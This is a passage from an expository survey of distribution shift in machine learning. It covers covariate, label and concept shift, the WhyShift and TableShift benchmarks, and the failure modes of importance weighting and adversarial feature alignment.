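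Unlabelled target data can show which source labels matter, but not whether a label has changed. Redko and colleagues describe a case in which the learner needs unlabelled target data. Two points on opposite sides of the origin have the label 1, and the origin has the label 0. No linear classifier can label all three correctly, because the origin lies midway between the other two. The source contains all three points equally often, while the target contains only the origin and one of the others. Source data cannot show the learner which one, but an unlabelled target sample soon does, and the learner can then choose a linear classifier that labels both target points correctly.

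### Smoothness and other additions

The 870 trillion examples are necessary only if the labels follow no pattern, so that each image's label reveals nothing about any other image. Real labels are usually smoother than this. One way to express smoothness is a Lipschitz condition with constant K, which for yes-or-no labels means that two inputs with different labels are at least 1/K apart. For inputs with d features between 0 and 1, Ben-David and Urner's lower bound becomes

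√((K + 1)^d · (1 − 2(ε + δ)))

With K = 9 and the same ε and δ, this comes to 8 examples for two features, about 77,000 for ten and 7.7 billion for twenty. Smoothness alone therefore removes the difficulty only when there are few features.

Ben-David considers the strict condition unrealistically optimistic, since it requires a clear gap between the classes everywhere. A weaker version, probabilistic Lipschitzness, allows a share φ(K) of inputs to break it. In other words, the boundaries between classes mostly run through regions with few examples. Under this condition, covariate shift and a positive weight ratio (here comparing the probabilities of regions, not single inputs), he gives a guarantee for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each target input like the closest source example:

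expected target error ≤ 2·opt + φ(K) + 4K · (√d / C) · m^(−1/(d+1))

Here opt is the lowest achievable target error and m is the number of source examples. The classifier does not learn from any target data, but with two features, K = 9 and C = ½, reducing the last term to 0.1 takes about a billion source examples. The classifier may do well with far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

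A learner who knows the form of the labelling function does not need the source and target inputs to overlap. If the true relation is a straight line, for instance, source data from one stretch of it determine the rest. The theorem by Ge and colleagues that Feng and Tian present assumes this kind of knowledge. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) states that guarantees under covariate shift also require either overlapping inputs or a known parametric form for the labelling function. Neither is easy to defend for images and text. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes targets that the source does not cover as typical of high-dimensional problems, and nobody knows the form of the function that relates an image's pixels to a diagnosis.

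### Is solvability a good reason to assume covariate shift?

Shimodaira wrote that covariate shift was easy to solve because of its simple structure, and this is still the most natural defence of the field's emphasis on it. The theorems weaken that defence considerably, because researchers can solve covariate shift only with overlap and a very large sample, with a correct model, or with labels that are smooth in a few dimensions.

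Still, calling the covariate shift assumption "irrelevant" seems too strong. Suppose the source in the second construction did contain the target inputs, with the label 1 in both domains. Half the divergence would still be about 0.95, so the bound based on divergence and λ would guarantee almost nothing. Yet weighting would find t = 1 and make no mistakes on the target. Covariate shift helps here in a way that a small λ cannot, because it justifies trusting the source labels near the target inputs.

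Solvability also does not explain why researchers would prefer covariate shift to label shift. Under label shift with ten classes, the learner must estimate nine unknown proportions, whereas under covariate shift it must estimate a density ratio over all possible inputs. *Dive into Deep Learning* observes that when both assumptions hold, methods based on label shift are often better, because labels usually have far fewer dimensions than inputs.

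Ben-David, Lu and colleagues propose three requirements for any assumption in domain adaptation. An expert in the subject should be able to judge whether the assumption holds, it should have a precise mathematical form, and it should be strong enough to support guarantees. They think very few assumptions in use meet all three. Covariate shift has a precise form but is not strong enough on its own to support guarantees. The first requirement matters most in practice, because without target labels an expert's judgement is the only evidence about whether the labelling rule has stayed the same.

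### What a few target labels can test

Covariate shift is compatible with any distribution of target inputs, so no unlabelled sample can contradict it. Unlabelled data can sometimes contradict label shift, which at the clinic requires that between 20% and 80% of patients have the symptom. A share of 90% would therefore rule it out, but a share of 50% would not confirm it, since the referral unit has the same share.

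*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes testable learning with distribution shift, a recent line of research in which the learner examines the unlabelled target sample and either returns a low-error classifier or rejects the sample. This can protect against inputs that have moved too far from the source, but not against swapped cat and dog labels. The photographs are the same under either labelling, so the learner has to accept both targets or reject both. Any guarantee of low error after acceptance therefore depends on a further assumption about the labels.

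A small labelled target sample can test whether P(Y|X) has changed. Suppose the clinic diagnoses 20 target patients with the symptom and knows from plentiful source data that 31% of such patients used to be sick. If nothing has changed, about six of the 20 will be sick, and the chance that 11 or more are sick is only 2%. Under the wider definition that chance is 89%, and in the outbreak it is over 99%. Twenty diagnoses can thus reveal a large change that no number of unlabelled records could. Detecting a smaller change takes more diagnoses. With the new strain, the share falls from 31% to 22%, and the clinic would need about 190 patients with the symptom for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

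The clinic can choose which patients to diagnose by their symptoms, because that leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, but not by anything else connected with the disease. If doctors diagnose only the patients who already worry them for reasons missing from the records, the labelling rule will seem to have changed even if it hasn't.

This test compares patients with the same input, which is possible when the only input is one symptom but not when it is an X-ray, because no two X-rays are identical. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues point out that when no input occurs in both samples, any labels are consistent with covariate shift. A test on such data must assume something that makes different inputs comparable, such as that the labelling rule is smooth or follows a particular model.

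One way to detect a changed labelling rule is to compare a classifier's actual error on the labelled target sample with the error expected under covariate shift, which is calculated by applying the importance weights to the source errors. A rise in error alone is not sufficient evidence, because covariate shift can cause one too. For the classifier that predicts "healthy" for everybody, the expected and actual errors are both 17% at the referral unit. In the outbreak, the unlabelled data are the same, so the expected error is again 17%, but the actual error is 50%. Among 50 diagnosed patients, the clinic would expect about eight mistakes and find about 25. The test misses changes that hardly affect the error, such as the new strain, for which the expected error is 9% and the actual error is 10%.

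Another option is to fit the same model to both domains and compare the parameters, but if the model is misspecified, these can differ even when the relation is the same. In the earlier example with y = x², a researcher who trusted the straight-line model would find different slopes in source and target and wrongly conclude that the relation had changed.

A test that finds no change is weaker evidence than one that finds a change, because the labelled sample may miss the patients whose diagnoses changed. If a hospital has reversed its diagnosis for a group that makes up 1% of its patients, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group. The hospital would need to diagnose a random sample of about 300 patients to reduce that chance to 5%.

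## When does the labelling rule stay fixed in real data?

Assuming a fixed P(Y|X) is often reasonable for photographs and written text, because people choose the label by looking at the input. It is less reasonable for records about people, such as census forms or hospital files, because the outcome usually depends on things that nobody wrote down. In one large study of such data, changes in P(Y|X) account for most of the large drops in accuracy.

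### Labels that people assign from the input

An annotator labels a photograph from the same image the model receives. A picture of a bicycle shows a bicycle whether it comes from a shop's website or someone's phone, so P(Y|X) is unlikely to change. Liu, Wang and colleagues make this argument for computer vision in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), and expect exceptions only where the labels contain many errors. One of them, Hongseok Namkoong, adds in the lecture slides *Week 2* (2025) that an image contains all the information needed to predict its label, so the same image will not have different labels in training and testing.

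The standard benchmarks for domain adaptation have a fixed labelling rule built in. Office-31 has 31 kinds of office object, in pictures from an online shop, a digital camera and a webcam. Office-Home has 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, including clip art and ordinary photographs. VisDA has 12 classes, with computer renderings as the source and real images as the target, and DomainNet has 345 classes in six styles. In each benchmark, all the domains share one list of class names. A drawing of a bicycle can only be labelled "bicycle", so the data cannot include a case where the same picture would have different labels in two domains.

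A shared list of classes leaves the class proportions free, so a benchmark can combine a change of style with label shift. Two groups of annotators can also draw the line between "cup" and "mug" in different places. Clip art never matches a photograph pixel for pixel, so no input occurs in both domains, and any labels would be consistent with covariate shift. Transfer from photographs to clip art therefore depends on a stronger assumption than a fixed P(Y|X), which the shared list supplies, that pictures of the same kind of object have the same name however different they look.

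*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists other image datasets in which the shift is a change in the background, the camera position, the institution that supplied the images or the demographic group of the people in them. ImageNet-C corrupts the images, for example by blurring them, and keeps the original labels. Yu and colleagues note that most of these datasets cover only one kind of shift. In most of them, researchers change something about the picture without changing what the label means.

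However, the rule is fixed only for the whole input. WaterBirds, one of the datasets that change the background, pairs pictures of birds with scenes of land or water. Suppose 95% of the birds shown over water are waterbirds in the source, but only 50% are in the target. Anyone who looks at the bird can still name it, so P(Y|X) is the same. But for a model that uses only the background, the probability of a waterbird given water has fallen from 95% to 50%, which is a large concept shift.

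In some image tasks, nobody could read the label off the image. In PovertyMap, which Yu and colleagues also list, the model predicts an index of household wealth from a satellite picture. Two villages that look the same from above may differ in wealth, and the relation between roofs and wealth may differ between countries. If the label for a medical scan is a radiologist's reading, the radiologist and the model have the same information, but if it is a biopsy result, it may depend on things that the scan doesn't show. A stranger's judgement of whether a review sounds positive depends on the words alone, while the number of stars depends on the reviewer, who may write "does the job" and mean three stars or five. The format of the data is therefore a rough guide at best to whether the labelling rule stays fixed, and it is more useful to ask how each label was produced.

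### Which way the causation runs

Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, offer a more general way to judge which distribution will stay fixed. They assume that the way a cause produces its effect doesn't depend on how common the cause is. Smoking damages lungs in the same way whether a tenth or a half of the population smokes. P(effect|cause) should therefore stay the same when P(cause) changes.

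If X causes Y, P(Y|X) tends to stay the same when P(X) changes, which is covariate shift. If Y causes X, P(X|Y) tends to stay the same when P(Y) changes, which is label shift. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) then changes along with P(Y). The outbreak at the clinic is an example of label shift, because the disease (Y) causes the symptom (X).

The argument also applies to unlabelled data. When X causes Y, P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X), so more unlabelled inputs don't help to learn the labelling rule. When Y causes X, the inputs are a mixture of what each label produces, and a change in the mixture can show how common each label has become. This agrees with the previous section's results on what unlabelled target data can identify.

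For an image, whether X causes Y or Y causes X depends on what Y stands for. The object in front of the camera causes the image, and the image causes the annotator's choice of label. If Y is the annotator's label, X causes Y, so by this argument P(Y|X) should be stable. If Y is the disease behind a scan, Y causes X.

A synthetic dataset in Yu and colleagues' survey shows how much can depend on the direction. It comes from research on invariant learning, which looks for relations that hold in every training environment. The number E differs between environments, and all the noise has a mean of zero:

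x₁ = noise with variance E²

y = x₁ + noise with variance E²

x₂ = y + noise with variance 1

Here x₁ causes y, and y causes x₂. A regression of y on x₁ gives a slope of 1 in every environment. A regression of y on x₂ gives a slope of 2E²/(2E² + 1), which is 2/3 when E is 1 and 8/9 when E is 2. If a model uses both inputs, the best weights are ½ each when E is 1, but 1/5 for x₁ and 4/5 for x₂ when E is 2. Using x₂ therefore improves predictions within each environment but makes the model transfer less well to others. Even for x₁, only the mean of y given x₁ is stable. The noise in y grows with E, so P(y|x₁) is not strictly fixed.

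Real records usually contain both causes and effects of the outcome. A patient's file might list smoking, which causes the disease, and a cough, which the disease causes, so the causal argument can't settle whether the labelling rule stays fixed for the file as a whole. The argument also describes only what tends to happen. A new strain changes how the disease produces symptoms, and a wider definition changes which patients count as sick, whatever the direction of causation. Conversely, the referral unit kept P(Y|X) fixed even though the disease causes the symptom, because it admitted patients by symptom alone. The causal argument is a sensible starting point for an expert's judgement, but the expert also needs to know how the data were selected and who defined the labels.

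### When a cause is missing from the data

The argument can also fail when X leaves out one of the causes of Y, as with vaccination at the two clinics. Suppose that an outcome has a probability of 0.8 for people with a certain factor and 0.2 for everybody else. Nobody has recorded the factor, and it is independent of the recorded inputs. In the source region 25% of people have it, and in the target region 75% do. For every input x,

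source: P(Y=1|x) = 0.25 · 0.8 + 0.75 · 0.2 = 0.35

target: P(Y=1|x) = 0.75 · 0.8 + 0.25 · 0.2 = 0.65

The best prediction is 0 for everybody in the source region and 1 for everybody in the target region. A classifier trained on the source is therefore wrong for 35% of people there and 65% of people in the target. Yet the same process produces the outcome in both regions. If the factor were recorded, the probability of the outcome would be 0.8 or 0.2 depending on the factor, in both regions, and a model that used it would have an error of 20% in each.

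If π is the share of people with input x who have the factor, then P(Y=1|x) = 0.2 + 0.6π. Between regions, the rule changes by the factor's effect (0.6) times the change in π. A missing factor, however strong its effect, therefore does not harm the transfer if π is the same in both regions.

The same formula explains why photographs are safer than tables. If the input reveals the factor, π is 0 or 1 for each x in both regions, so it can't change. Partial information also helps. Suppose the records contain a proxy that agrees with the factor 90% of the time in both regions. Among people whose proxy indicates that the factor is present, the probability of the outcome is 0.65 in the source and 0.78 in the target. Among the others, it is 0.22 and 0.35. The rule now changes by 13 percentage points instead of 30, and the best prediction for each group is the same in both regions.

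Tables often lack such variables. Namkoong's slides give the average rent of a one-bedroom flat as $3,075 in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh. A table that lists a flat's size and age but not its location would not explain the difference. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that income predictions similarly fail because income depends on economic and political conditions that vary from place to place and don't appear in the records.

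### Splitting a drop in accuracy into two parts

A change in P(Y|X) matters in practice if it makes predictions worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate how much of a drop in accuracy comes from this change, using a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), by Tiffany Cai, Namkoong and Steve Yadlowsky. Like Chen and Xia's estimator, the method requires labelled data from both domains.

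As with the disagreement term in the learning bounds, a comparison of P(Y|X) makes sense only at inputs that both domains contain. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared distribution of inputs, with density

s(x) ∝ P_S(x) P_T(x) / (P_S(x) + P_T(x))

which is high only where source and target inputs are both common. Let r_S(x) be the probability that the source model h is wrong about a source example with input x, and r_T(x) the same for a target example. The rise in error then has three parts:

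ε_T(h) − ε_S(h) = (E_shared[r_S] − E_S[r_S]) + E_shared[r_T − r_S] + (E_T[r_T] − E_shared[r_T])

In the first part, the inputs change from the source mix to the shared mix while the labelling rule remains the source's. In the second, the inputs remain the same and the target's rule replaces the source's. In the third, the inputs change from the shared mix to the target mix. WhyShift, a benchmark by Liu, Wang and colleagues, counts the second part as the effect of P(Y|X) and the sum of the other two as the effect of P(X).

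The clinic from the first section shows what the method does with each type of shift. The classifier again predicts "healthy" for everybody. After the outbreak, for example, 26% of source patients, 50% of target patients and 36% of the shared mix have the symptom. The figures in the table are percentage points of error.

| Change | Total rise in error | Source to shared inputs | Change of rule | Shared to target inputs | Share due to P(Y\|X) |
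|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral by symptom (covariate shift) | 6.7 | 2.9 | 0 | 3.8 | 0% |
| Outbreak (label shift) | 40.0 | 2.9 | 28.9 | 8.1 | 72% |
| New strain (conditional shift) | 0 | −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.2 | None defined |
| Wider definition (concept shift) | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 | 0 | 100% |

The method gives the right answer for the referral unit and for the wider definition. This improves on Chen and Xia's measure of concept shift, which can be large under pure covariate shift. But the method attributes most of the drop in performance from the outbreak to P(Y|X), although the outbreak is pure label shift. This is correct by the method's definitions, since label shift does change P(Y|X). A large middle part is therefore not evidence of a changed definition or mechanism. With the new strain, the error doesn't rise, so there is no drop to divide.

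The method can also err in the other direction. If the target contains inputs that are rare in the source and labelled differently in the two domains, the extra mistakes fall mostly into the third part, and the method counts them as an effect of P(X).

According to Namkoong's slides, the remedy depends on which part is large: domain adaptation such as importance weighting for the first, new data or new input variables for the middle one, and labels on the new kinds of input for the third. The slides give examples from three models that predict whether people have a job. When the source had too many people aged 25 or under, the first part was substantial. When it had nobody older than 25, the third part was responsible. The third model, trained in West Virginia, did not use people's education. When the researchers applied it in Maryland, the middle part showed a change in P(Y|X), which Namkoong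 attributes to the missing variable.

The journal version of the method also covers images. It reports that the decomposition helps explain why certain adaptation methods fail to improve satellite image classification, so the question is not limited to tabular data.

### What WhyShift found

Liu, Wang and colleagues began by asking whether existing tabular benchmarks contain much concept shift. They took five that researchers use to compare demographic groups, trained a model on the largest group and tested it on the smallest. In one of them, for instance, they trained on white men and tested on non-white women. They then compared the model with the best one for the target group, using a measure called relative regret:

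relative regret = (target error of the source-trained model) / (lowest target error of any model in the class) − 1

The value was small in all five, and they conclude that P(Y|X) is largely transferable between these groups. The measure supports the slightly weaker conclusion that the best predictions are transferable. With the new strain, P(Y|X) changes but "healthy" remains the best prediction, so relative regret is zero. Relative regret can also be positive when P(Y|X) is fixed, if the model is misspecified. In the example with y = x², the source line's squared error on the target is more than 17 times that of the best line.

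WhyShift uses five datasets. Three come from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, and are used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has moved house in the past year or has public health insurance. The other two are used to predict the severity of traffic accidents and the length of taxi rides. Most settings involve training a model in one state or city and testing it in others, though some compare different years. Liu, Wang and colleagues ran 22 methods with up to 200 configurations each and selected seven source–target pairs to report in detail. For the decomposition, they used XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

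| Task | Source → target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) | R² between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
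| Public insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The natural shifts contained so little covariate shift that the researchers created the last shift themselves, by changing the proportions of two age groups. As expected, the method attributes none of the resulting performance drop to a change in P(Y|X).

The final column concerns a pattern called accuracy on the line. Earlier studies, mostly of images, had found that models with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy, almost in a straight line. R² measures how well a straight line fits, with 1 as a perfect fit. The fit is good in the two settings where covariate shift dominates and poor in the other five. In the accident data, choosing between XGBoost and logistic regression by their accuracy in California would mean choosing the less accurate model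 for Oregon. XGBoost had the higher accuracy in California, at 86.6% compared with 82.3%, but the lower accuracy in Oregon, at 65.4% compared with 67.7%.

The pattern is less regular within the five settings where P(Y|X) dominates. Taxi rides have the highest share due to P(Y|X) and the best fit of the five, while accidents have the lowest share and the worst fit. So the table supports a difference between the two groups of settings, but it doesn't show that fit steadily worsens as concept shift grows.

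Methods designed for robustness brought no general improvement. The main family, distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the error on the worst of a set of distributions close to the source, rather than the average error on the source itself. Five versions, all built on a neural network, reached 78.3% to 78.6% in Hawaii, compared with 76.4% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. In Louisiana they reached 59.4% to 66.9%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training. Combinations of decision trees were among the three most accurate classes of method in six of the seven settings, but their accuracy fell about as much as that of other methods. They did well in the target mainly because they were more accurate in the source.

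The strongest evidence for a missing variable comes from Puerto Rico. Liu, Wang and colleagues looked for the people whose predictions differed most between the models for California and Puerto Rico, and found college graduates in jobs such as management, law and education. These jobs depend on communication, and Puerto Rico's main language is Spanish, so the researchers added each person's English proficiency from the census survey. This reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding the variable made no significant improvement in South Dakota, where the main language is the same as in California.

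This fits the missing-variable example well, though it doesn't prove that language is the cause. In the census data, 41% of Californians earn more than $50,000, but only 11% of Puerto Ricans do. Adding a variable for any trait that is associated with low earnings in California and common in Puerto Rico would lower the predictions for Puerto Rico and make them more accurate. Liu, Wang and colleagues write only that the missing variable "may be one cause".

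They have since revised the paper under the title *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*. The 2023 conference version reports more than 86,000 configurations. The November 2024 revision reports 60,000, also on five datasets, and adds that the choice of model class and its settings had a bigger effect than the set of distributions that a robust method guards against. The August 2025 revision covers eight datasets, 172 source–target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Both revisions find that concept shift is the most common type of shift and that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones.

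### How common is concept shift in tables?

WhyShift (2023) is most often quoted for the share of accuracy drops caused mainly by changes in P(Y|X), but it gives two values for that share. The introduction gives 80% of the 169 source–target pairs whose accuracy fell by more than 8 points. The body gives 87.2%, apparently for the same pairs, and defines "mainly" as more than half of the drop. Changes in P(Y|X) account for more than 60% of the drop in 70.2% of the pairs, so in about one pair in six they account for only 50–60% of it, and the two types of shift contributed almost equally.

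It is also wrong to describe the 169 pairs as having a large drop. According to the appendix, they are all the pairs in the main settings, before any selection. The appendix also lists how many pairs in each setting lost more than 5 points. For the income model from California, only 14 of the 50 targets did. Across the main settings, at most 105 pairs lost more than 5 points, so the number that lost more than 8, which the paper doesn't give, must be well below 169.

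Summed across all 22 settings in the benchmark, the appendix's list has P(Y|X) dominating in 280 out of 350 pairs, or 80%. The introduction's figure may come from this total, although the thresholds differ. One row of the list must contain an error, since it counts 31 pairs for a setting with only 13 targets. Without that row, the share is 85%. The exact percentage is uncertain, but P(Y|X) dominates in a large majority of pairs with or without the row.

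That majority is only among shifts that do damage, because the threshold requires a drop of at least 5 or 8 points. Storkey argued that covariate shift makes no difference to a model that captures the true P(Y|X), and a flexible model trained on thousands of examples may come close to that. Large covariate shifts may therefore be common in these data without causing a large drop. A change in P(Y|X) that leaves the best prediction unchanged, like the new strain, would also not meet the threshold. WhyShift shows that concept shift (in the broad sense that includes label shift) accounts for most serious failures in its settings, but not how often each type of shift occurs.

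The choice of data matters as much. Of the 169 pairs, 150 compare American states or Puerto Rico on three questions from the same census survey. Each question has only one source state, so its 50 pairs are not independent. A peculiarity of Nebraska, for example, would affect all 50 pairs that use it as the source. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, a 2024 study of the same three questions, uses 7,650 pairs, which removes the dependence on a few source states but adds no new subject matter.

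Outside the census comparisons between states, the results are mixed. Liu, Wang and colleagues write that covariate shift is prominent only in shifts over time, but their appendix also shows it to be larger than concept shift for accident models from California, Florida and Minnesota. For accidents in Texas, the shift in P(Y|X) dominates in all seven pairs. When they trained on insurance data from 2010 and tested on later years in the same state, covariate shift dominated in all four pairs where performance dropped by more than 5 points. This task uses the same 18 input variables as the comparisons between states, so a single prediction task can show mainly concept shift between places and mainly covariate shift over time.

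### TableShift and the role of the outcome rate

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt reached conclusions that at first seem to contradict WhyShift in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. Their benchmark has 15 tasks from medicine, finance, education and public policy. In one, a model predicts which diabetic patients will return to hospital, when the target patients arrived by a different route from those in the training data. Like Liu, Wang and colleagues, they looked for shifts that hurt performance, and they included only tasks on which a well-tuned ordinary model did significantly worse in the target. The drops range from 1.3 points for predicting income in another region to 34.5 points for predicting students' answers at another school.

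In TableShift, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.81 across 19 methods and all 15 tasks, so accuracy on the line seemed to hold. But this figure pools different tasks, whereas each R² in WhyShift comes from a single source–target pair. For example, two models might score 90% and 92% in the source and 85% and 83% in the target on an easy task, then 70% and 72% in the source and 65% and 63% in the target on a hard one. The correlation over all four results is 0.98 because the easy task is easier in both domains, yet within each task the model that is better in the source is worse in the target. TableShift's correlation is therefore compatible with the weak correlations in WhyShift, and only the WhyShift results show whether a practitioner can rely on source accuracy to choose between models.

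The two benchmarks also seem to disagree about the cause of the drops. In TableShift, the size of the drop correlated (0.71) with the change in how common each label was. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the size of the drop and their measures of covariate shift or concept shift. As an exploratory finding, they suggest that the part of the drops not explained by the change in label frequency may come more from covariate shift than from concept shift.

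Part of this disagreement comes from how each study divides up the distribution. WhyShift has only two categories, P(X) and P(Y|X), and the clinic's outbreak shows that a change in the outcome rate can fall largely into the second. TableShift measures the outcome rate separately, so it could associate with P(Y) a drop that WhyShift attributes to P(Y|X). Puerto Rico may be such a case. In its data, 89% of people earn $50,000 or less, so predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000 would be right more often than any of the 22 methods, the best of which averaged 73.6%.

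Puerto Rico is a case of label shift if P(X|Y) is the same there as in California, meaning that high earners in both places have the same mix of ages, jobs and education, and likewise for low earners. The reweighting formula from the first section would then repair the model. WhyShift doesn't test this. TableShift includes methods meant to withstand a change in the outcome rate, and they didn't remove the drops. But its models had no information about the target, not even unlabelled inputs, so this is weak evidence about whether a correction that uses an estimate of the new rate would work.

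The two studies agree on robust methods. None of the methods in TableShift consistently beat ordinary combinations of decision trees. Some domain generalisation methods narrowed the accuracy gap between source and target, but they did so by lowering accuracy in the source without raising it in the target.

More recent research has questioned how both benchmarks divide their data. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) contrasts TableShift's division by domain with TabReD, a benchmark from the same year that trains on earlier records and tests on later ones. The TabReD paper argues that all tabular data is temporal and that industrial applications in particular should divide it by time. If WhyShift's comparisons between years are typical, benchmarks split by time will contain more covariate shift than comparisons between places, but this is weak evidence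 because it comes from only four pairs for one insurance question.

A company that uses a model over time can also face both shifts at once. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a large American online retailer that used a model to identify customers who were likely to leave. After a marketing campaign brought in new customers, the model was much less accurate for them, but the company only discovered this a few months later, when it could see who had left. Its analysis found two major types of shift, one of which was covariate shift, because the campaign had changed the mix of customers.

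## What goes wrong when a method built for covariate shift meets another shift?

A method that relies on a fixed P(Y|X) still returns a model when P(Y|X) changes, but that model can be worse than one trained on the source data without adaptation. Reweighting and feature alignment fail for different reasons, and feature alignment can fail even when P(Y|X) is fixed.

### Reweighting can favour out-of-date labels

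Suppose a population has two groups. Group A makes up 80% of the source and 20% of the target, and its members are always positive. Group B makes up the rest, and its members are negative in the source but positive in the target. The model is so simple that it must give everyone the same label.

In the source, 80% of people are positive, so ordinary training produces a model that predicts "positive" for everybody. This model makes no mistakes in the target, where everybody is positive. The importance weights are 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 for group A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for group B. After weighting, positives make up 0.8 · 1/4 = 20% of the source and negatives make up 0.2 · 4 = 80%. Weighted training therefore produces a model that predicts "negative" for everybody and is wrong about everybody in the target.

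The weights are correct, and better estimates of them would not help. They make the source inputs match the target inputs exactly, but every label still comes from the source. Weighted training minimises

Σ P_T(x) P_S(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y)

which is the risk in a population with the target's inputs and the source's labelling rule. In the example, group B is the largest group in the target, so its source labels get the most weight, and those are the labels that have changed. Weighted cross-validation has the same flaw. It would put the error of "negative" at 20% and the error of "positive" at 80%, when the true figures are 100% and 0%.

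The labels in group B have to change a good deal before weighting does harm. If a share q of group B is positive in the target, the share of positives in the whole target is 0.2 + 0.8q. "Positive" is the better prediction only when this share exceeds 0.5, which means q must exceed 0.375. With q = 0, covariate shift holds, and weighting cuts the target error from 80% to 20%. With q = 0.2, the labelling rule has changed, but weighting still cuts the error from 64% to 36%.

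The harm also depends on the model being too simple to give each group its own label. A model that can do so learns "positive" for A and "negative" for B, and in the original example it mislabels 80% of the target with or without weights.

### How adversarial alignment works

Feature alignment changes how the model represents its inputs. The best-known version is the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, which Ganin and colleagues described in 2016. Its feature extractor f turns an input x into a list of numbers, f(x). The classifier C uses f(x) to predict the label, and the discriminator D uses it to estimate the probability that x is a target input.

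Liu and colleagues give the objective of each part in their review of deep learning methods. Each round of training uses some labelled source examples and some unlabelled target inputs, and has four steps:

1. The extractor computes features for all the inputs.
2. The classifier predicts the labels of the source examples. Training adjusts it to increase E_S log C(f(x), y), where C(f(x), y) is the probability it gives to the correct label.
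3. The discriminator guesses which domain each input came from. Training adjusts it to increase E_S log(1 − D(f(x))) + E_T log D(f(x)), so that it gives low values to source features and high values to target features.
4. Training adjusts the extractor to increase E_S log C(f(x), y) + c · E_T log(1 − D(f(x))). The first term keeps the features useful to the classifier, and the second makes target features look like source features to the discriminator.

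The number c sets the weight given to alignment. DANN combines the last two steps by placing a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator. This layer passes features forward unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradient on the way back, so a signal that improves the discriminator pushes the extractor in the opposite direction. Ideally, training ends when the discriminator can only guess.

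Target labels appear in none of these formulas. Liu and colleagues treat the disagreement between the two labelling rules as negligible.

### Perfect alignment with every label wrong

Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which the disagreement is as large as possible. The inputs are the same as in their earlier example, with the source spread evenly between −1 and 0 and the target between 1 and 2. In both domains the label is 1 between −½ and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere.

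If the extractor adds 1 to each source input and subtracts 1 from each target input, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no discriminator can tell them apart. But features above ½ have label 1 in the source, while features below ½ have label 1 in the target. Any prediction for a given feature value is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other. A classifier's source and target error rates must sum to 1, so one that makes no errors on the source misclassifies the entire target.

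An extractor that adds 1 to each source input and replaces each target input x with 2 − x would have worked. Its features also lie evenly between 0 and 1 in both domains, but those above ½ have the label 1 in both. The two extractors have the same source error and the same alignment, so the training objective does not favour the one that works.

Before alignment, a single labelling rule fits both domains, so the original data satisfy covariate shift. The feature extractor then creates a conditional shift by giving each class different features in source and target. A network that starts by giving similar pictures similar features may be unlikely to swap whole classes this way, but the objective does not prevent it.

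### Aligned features and unequal class proportions

The counterexample requires an unlucky choice of extractor, but when the share of positives differs between the domains, every extractor that aligns the features perfectly leads to errors.

Let p_S and p_T be the shares of positives in source and target. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them predicts "positive" for the same share q of each. Missed positives lower the predicted share and false alarms raise it, so the predicted share can't differ from the true share by more than the error rate:

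ε_S ≥ |p_S − q| and ε_T ≥ |p_T − q|

Adding the two gives

ε_S + ε_T ≥ |p_S − p_T|

If 10% of source patients and 50% of target patients are sick, the source and target error rates after alignment sum to at least 0.4. A classifier with no source errors predicts "sick" for 10% of patients in both domains, so its target error is at least 40%. This is true even if the scans showed the disease clearly enough for a perfect classifier before alignment. If alignment is incomplete and the predicted shares can differ by up to δ, the minimum sum of the errors falls to |p_S − p_T| − δ, where p_S and p_T are the shares of source and target patients who are sick.

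Zhao and colleagues prove a more general version:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(Y) − d_JS(Z))²

Here d_JS(Y) and d_JS(Z) are the Jensen–Shannon distances between the source and target distributions of the labels and of the features. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The theorem applies when d_JS(Y) is at least as large as d_JS(Z). For shares of 10% and 50% and perfect alignment, d_JS(Y) is about 0.38 and the bound is about 0.07, much weaker than the 0.4 from the direct argument. Both bounds are 0 when the class proportions are equal, but the method can still fail in that case, as the counterexample shows.

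Zhao and colleagues' theorem sets a minimum for the sum of the source and target errors. Both errors can fall while their sum is above that minimum, so the theorem does not establish the paper's conclusion that reducing the source error on aligned features "will only increase the target error".

They trained DANN to recognise digits from three datasets (MNIST, USPS and SVHN) whose digit frequencies differ. In the four tasks they plot, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. The decline fits the theory, but the experiments do not separate the effect of differing class proportions from other effects of long training.

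### Changing the class proportions on purpose

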